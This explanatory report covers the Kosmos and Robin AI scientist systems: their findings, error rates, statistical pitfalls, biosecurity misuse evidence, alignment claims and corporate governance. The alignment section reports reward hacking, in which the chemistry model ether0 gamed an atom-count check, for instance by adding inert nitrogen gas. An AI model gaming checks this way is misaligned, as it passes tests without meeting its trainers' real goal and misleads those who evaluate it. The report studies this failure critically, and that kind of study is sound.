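Mitchener and colleagues report seven discoveries. Three reproduce earlier findings, and the team counts the other four as new contributions.

One of the reproductions used data from mice. Researchers had activated a group of brain cells that lowers body temperature, and found that the cold mice suffered less brain injury. Before publishing, they gave Kosmos their measurements of chemicals in the mice's brains. Kosmos found that the largest changes involved nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Levels of the raw materials had fallen and levels of finished nucleotides had risen, which suggested that the cells were recycling old parts to save energy. The original team had reached the same conclusion, and the two lists of top 15 chemicals had nine in common.

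Kosmos then inferred that the cells were not making nucleotides from scratch. The data could not support this, because they showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it.

The finding that Mitchener and colleagues present as new to science concerns Alzheimer's disease. Neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, are among the first to develop the tangles of tau protein that mark the disease. Kosmos received gene-activity data from young and old mice and compared entorhinal neurons with more resilient ones. It first picked out *Atp10a*, a gene that became less active with age. The gene encodes a flippase, one of the proteins that keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that the genes for nine of them had also become less active.

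Kosmos proposed that without enough flippases, a fat called phosphatidylserine reaches the outside of the neuron, where it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. The same signal triggers RPE cells to eat worn-out fragments in the eye. In support, it found that microglia in the old mice had more active genes for detecting and eating cells with this signal.

The team saw a weaker version of the same pattern in another group's mouse data. In samples from people with early Alzheimer's, flippase activity had fallen in the entorhinal cortex but not in a region that the disease reaches later. All of this evidence is about gene activity. Confirming the mechanism would require showing that the fat is on the surface of ageing neurons and that microglia eat the neurons because of it. Rodriques and Hinks wrote in November 2025 that laboratory tests were under way. *How We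 Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) mentions the entorhinal question but gives no laboratory result.

*When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside evaluation, tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology. One held up, identifying the gene *CDO1* as a regulator that was not an obvious candidate, and another failed. The third had some value for predicting patient outcomes, but the signal was not unique to what Kosmos had proposed.

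### The 2026 rebuild

These figures are for a version of Kosmos that Edison has since replaced. White and colleagues write that that version took one prompt and worked alone for a long time, whatever the question. A user who asked whether it was safe to take two Claritin tablets in a day could get an elaborate model of how the body processes the drug.

The new Kosmos is a persistent agent that writes its own code for almost everything, whereas the old one sent tasks to agents with hand-built tools. It can discuss the approach with the user, accept corrections, run ten literature searches at once and email the user about new papers the next day. White and colleagues say it now "feels like a competent colleague", but they give no new accuracy figures. Several drug companies use it, including Incyte. The underlying language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the old error rates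 may well overstate the current ones. The redesign also involves people during the work, which the 2025 version did not.

### White's test

White's definition requires an AI scientist to choose its own intermediate steps and to produce experimental results, an analysis and a paper fit for peer review.

Rodriques and colleagues called Robin's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". That is a fair description of the hypotheses, but less fair for the rest of the work. The original Robin nearly always used its tools in the same order, so FutureHouse rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps. Scientists turned Robin's outlines into laboratory protocols, told Finch what type of analysis to run, and wrote the manuscript, which passed peer review at *Nature*.

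Kosmos does better than Robin at choosing its own steps, since each cycle depends on what the previous ones found. But like Robin, it does not pass the whole test, because it has no experimental results of its own and experts must read its reports closely to tell which discoveries are real and worth pursuing.

### Closing the loop

White's test requires one discovery, but a working scientist also has to learn from failed experiments and try again, often for years. Zitnik argues that this is the weak point of AI in biomedicine. In mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate answer at once and at almost no cost, so an AI system can generate many answers and keep the good ones. A biological test is slow and expensive, and usually answers only part of the question. An AI scientist would have to learn from a few noisy results that arrive days or months apart.

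Robin completed only two rounds of this loop, both testing drugs, and humans did the bench work. Kosmos alternated between data analysis and reading, without running new experiments. A survey of the field, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), counts only nine systems that close the loop. Only one of them had outside validation by physical experiment, a 2020 system for optimising materials that predates today's language models.

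*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that guided several rounds of real experiments to find aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen target. When a test against several targets showed that many strands stuck to the wrong ones, the agents traced the problem in the sequencing data and switched to other families of strands. The agents worked in a true closed loop, but they were searching among DNA sequences, which Rodriques would call a well-structured space. An open question about the cause of a disease is harder, because a failed experiment may not show what to try next.

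Zitnik's own proposal is less ambitious than full automation. AI would continuously check hypotheses against new results and record which result bears on which hypothesis, while scientists would still choose the experiments.

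## Errors, misuse and control

Scientists have to decide whether to believe an AI's finding before they spend months testing it. Rodriques thinks they should treat the AI as they would a colleague. Both can sound authoritative and be wrong, he told Duoto, so a scientist has to think the advice through. He suspects that people who trust models without thinking also trust other people without thinking.

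### Checking the work

Rodriques said on Hard Fork that Kosmos was about 80% right, which he thought was similar to a person given the same job. He said that anyone publishing its findings must check them, but that checking will always be much faster than producing the work.

Readers can often check Kosmos's claims about existing papers and data within minutes, because every statement in its reports links to its code or source. Testing a proposed mechanism in living cells takes far longer than the 12 hours Kosmos takes to propose it.

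The comparison with a colleague also leaves out volume, since few colleagues deliver several reports overnight, each based on dozens of papers and analyses. Rodriques told Hard Fork that users spend a long time trying to understand what Kosmos has told them. He also expected that they would "pretty soon" be able to accept its findings with less manual validation, which would require accuracy far above 80%.

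Rodriques's 2026 statements on errors are mostly about product features. He wrote in *Building AI-Native Biopharma* (2026) that the new Kosmos lets researchers trace its reasoning steps as well as its analyses. He added that Edison had validated the system by reproducing key stages in the development of a cancer drug, up to a mid-stage clinical trial, but he gave no error rate.

### A hundred analyses instead of one

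Rodriques also thinks AI scientists will make published research more reliable, especially by ending p-hacking. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, then reporting only that one. Rodriques told Duoto that an agent could instead run 100 analyses and report the whole spread of p-values, and that p-hacking would then be "no longer an issue".

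Suppose a drug has no effect at all, and a researcher runs 100 independent tests for one. Each has a 5% chance of a false positive, so about five will look significant. The chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%.

A researcher who runs 100 tests of a drug that does nothing, and reports only the best result, can almost always claim a discovery. If the researcher reports all 100, the five significant results won't mislead readers, who can see that the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as chance predicts. If the drug had real effects, more of the values would be near zero.

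But 100 analyses of the same data are not independent. If the treated mice happened to be healthier from the start, most of the analyses might find a benefit, and the surplus of p-values near zero would come from that one chance difference. If all 100 analyses always agreed, a useless drug would have a 95% chance of producing no false positives and a 5% chance of producing 100. Rodriques acknowledges this, saying that the spread of p-values is more informative if you know how correlated the tests are. Still, the surest way to rule out a chance difference in one group of mice is to test another group.

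White makes a more modest case for repetition. He told the podcast Latent Space in January 2026 that Edison can run an analysis 100 times to learn whether the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. These choices matter. On BixBench, the team's benchmark for biological data analysis, human experts agree with one another only about 70% of the time. Some of Edison's customers, for example, refuse to fill in missing data with estimates, while others do it routinely.

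Rodriques's remedy also requires every analysis to be visible, including those that found nothing. If each of the 166 analyses in an average Kosmos run tested for an effect that did not exist, about eight would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Rodriques and Hinks say they often run Kosmos several times on the same objective to explore different avenues, which gives more chances for a fluke. A link from a claim to its code shows how Kosmos reached that result, but a reader also needs to know how many other analyses it ran.

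### Significant but irrelevant

Rodriques and Hinks warn that Kosmos often "chases statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings". Reporting more p-values would not solve this, because a real difference can still be irrelevant. Suppose a gene's average activity differs by one-fiftieth of a standard deviation between two groups of 100,000 cells each. If each cell counts as an independent measurement, the p-value is below 0.00001, but the difference may be too small to affect the cells.

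White calls the ability to pick out what matters "scientific taste" and considers it the field's frontier. His team first tried training models on people's ratings of hypotheses. According to the summary of Latent Space's episode *Automating Science*, this failed because raters responded to tone and to how actionable an idea sounded, and gave too little thought to what would change if it were true. The team then began learning from which discoveries users clicked on or downloaded. These users have real research questions, but they can also click on exciting results that are wrong.

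### Misuse and the need for physical work

Rodriques has said much less about misuse. His clearest statement is in the March 2025 interview with Duoto, where he acknowledged that some people assume FutureHouse's systems will be dangerous. He granted that the ability to manipulate biology to cure disease can also create "things that are very dangerous", and said that FutureHouse thinks about this a lot. But he stressed that in biology "you have to bring things into the world". He seems to mean that a dangerous idea is harmless until somebody does the bench work, though he did not say so. His May 2026 announcement of the new Kosmos does not discuss misuse.

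Concern about misuse predates FutureHouse. ChemCrow, which White and his colleagues released in April 2023, caused enough alarm about chemical and biological weapons to prompt a White House briefing. White told Latent Space that these early fears had not come true, because most of the relevant information was already public and much of the difficulty was in handling materials. He thought newer systems might pose more realistic risks by troubleshooting laboratory work as it happens and by helping with computation, but said his opinion was "not formed fully".

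*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of whether the need for physical lab work protects against misuse. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

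Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

This only partly supports Rodriques's point. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They caution against treating this as a worst case, because they tested novices with mid-2025 models and no tools for automating laboratory work. They also supplied the laboratory and materials.

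Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks the field has paid too much attention to novices. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in January 2026, he argued that practical know-how is becoming a weaker barrier. His main evidence was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about why particular experiments went wrong. Experts scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, and the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%. Moulange concedes that a written test cannot measure manual skill.

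He expects AI to give the most help to people with enough training to use good advice but not enough to succeed without it. He cites Anthropic's studies of PhD-level biologists, in which each new generation of models gave more help on weapons-relevant tasks. Kosmos is built for trained researchers, so these studies are more relevant to it than a trial of novices. It remains unclear how far the need for know-how protects against misuse by partly trained people. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* says the share of expertise that nobody can write down is an open empirical question.

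Rodriques's reassurance would also weaken if his own programme succeeded, because he eventually wants robots to do the bench work. Robots still lack much of a biologist's sense of sight and touch, but some research already runs with little human help. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combines language models with a robot laboratory to study brewer's yeast. The system identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the trial of novices, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents coordinating biological software and laboratory automation could make dangerous capabilities more accessible. The need for physical work therefore limits the danger today, especially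 from untrained people, but it is a poor basis for a long-term safety plan.

### Would an AI scientist be better aligned?

The problem of control is that an AI system may not do what people intend, even when its users mean well. AI researchers call this the alignment problem. In the 2023 founding statement, Rodriques wrote that building an AI scientist was a key step towards "more capable and better-aligned general intelligences".

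He reasoned that an essential part of human thought is forming a model of the world and updating it under uncertainty. Biology is a good place to test this ability because so much of it is unknown, and a system cannot memorise answers that nobody has found.

This is a reasonable argument for "more capable", but it gives almost no reason to expect "better-aligned". A system could understand the world very accurately and use that understanding for a purpose nobody wanted. One could argue that scientific training improves alignment by teaching a system to show its evidence and admit uncertainty, which would make it easier to supervise. Rodriques did not make that argument in the statement, and it would need evidence that these habits carry over to other work and persist when a false answer would earn more reward.

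FutureHouse's experience with ether0, a chemistry model, shows why that evidence matters. White told Latent Space that the team rewarded the model for designing molecules with specified numbers of each type of atom, which a computer could check. The model kept finding strange ways to pass the check, which AI researchers call reward hacking, and the team kept adding rules to stop it. At one point the model began adding nitrogen gas, which a laboratory can buy but which took no part in the reaction.

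The episode gives some support to the 2023 claim because chemists could recognise and study the tricks. But it also shows that training on scientific problems does not by itself make a model pursue its trainers' real goal.

### From non-profit to company

The founding statement also said that being a non-profit gave FutureHouse "a unique ability to prioritize responsible use of AI", so that it could speed up science without sacrificing safety or helping bad actors. In March 2025 Rodriques told Duoto that he also favored a non-profit because he did not want commercial pressure to affect the quality of the technology, though he expected that demand would one day justify a for-profit spinout.

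That day came eight months later, when Rodriques and White announced Edison Scientific. They wrote that users had inundated them with requests for more capacity and that executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had shown interest. They did not think philanthropic money should pay for billing systems and customer support, and a company could raise more capital faster. FutureHouse would continue foundational research, while Edison took over the public platform and part of the staff.

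Both founders would run the charity and the company "for the time being". This creates a conflict of interest, because they could decide what the charity gives the company and on what terms. They promised "strict controls" against self-dealing and private benefit but did not describe them in the announcement. Such controls protect the charity's money and purpose but do not restrict what customers can do with Kosmos. Rodriques had said that non-profit status gave the freedom to put responsible use first, but the founders did not explain how the company would keep that freedom.

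Edison has since moved further into the drug industry. In May 2026 Rodriques announced a partnership to build Kosmos into research at the drug company Incyte. Partners can train the underlying models on their own data. In the same announcement, Edison replaced academics' 650 free credits a month with a single grant of 2,000, about three months' worth, until it could launch a new free tier. In June, Edison Scientific (2026) announced a venture with the investment firm Population Health Partners to create biotech companies. By then, Edison had raised $70 million from investors. Rodriques said more companies would mean "more shots on goal for patients". That is a real public benefit, but investors and customers now have a say in what gets built.

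### Published safeguards

In May 2026, Rodriques described two safeguards: secure data systems, which protect customers' secrets, and a record of each analysis, which helps users find mistakes. Neither stops a customer from asking for something harmful. Two months later, White, Skarlinski and Hinks (2026) wrote in *Announcing Edison Advances* that Edison wanted to learn how to make AI scientists "secure and safe for broad use" and what mistakes they make, which is a research aim rather than a policy.

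Neither these announcements nor the ones that launched FutureHouse and Edison explain which requests the systems refuse, how staff vet users, or what tests for dangerous abilities come before a release. Edison may have internal rules on all three. Kosmos may also benefit from other companies' safeguards, because Edison built it partly on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but models that Edison trains itself need their own safeguards.

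Access to the newest system is more restricted than access to the early agents was. In May 2025 FutureHouse opened four agents, including one based on ChemCrow, to researchers everywhere. Researchers now have to apply to use the new Kosmos, though Rodriques attributes this to limited capacity, not safety. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes hosted AI scientists as a form of managed access, in which customers can use a system without obtaining the model itself. The host can watch for misuse and close accounts. Edison also releases some models for anyone to download, and it cannot revoke access to copies people already have.
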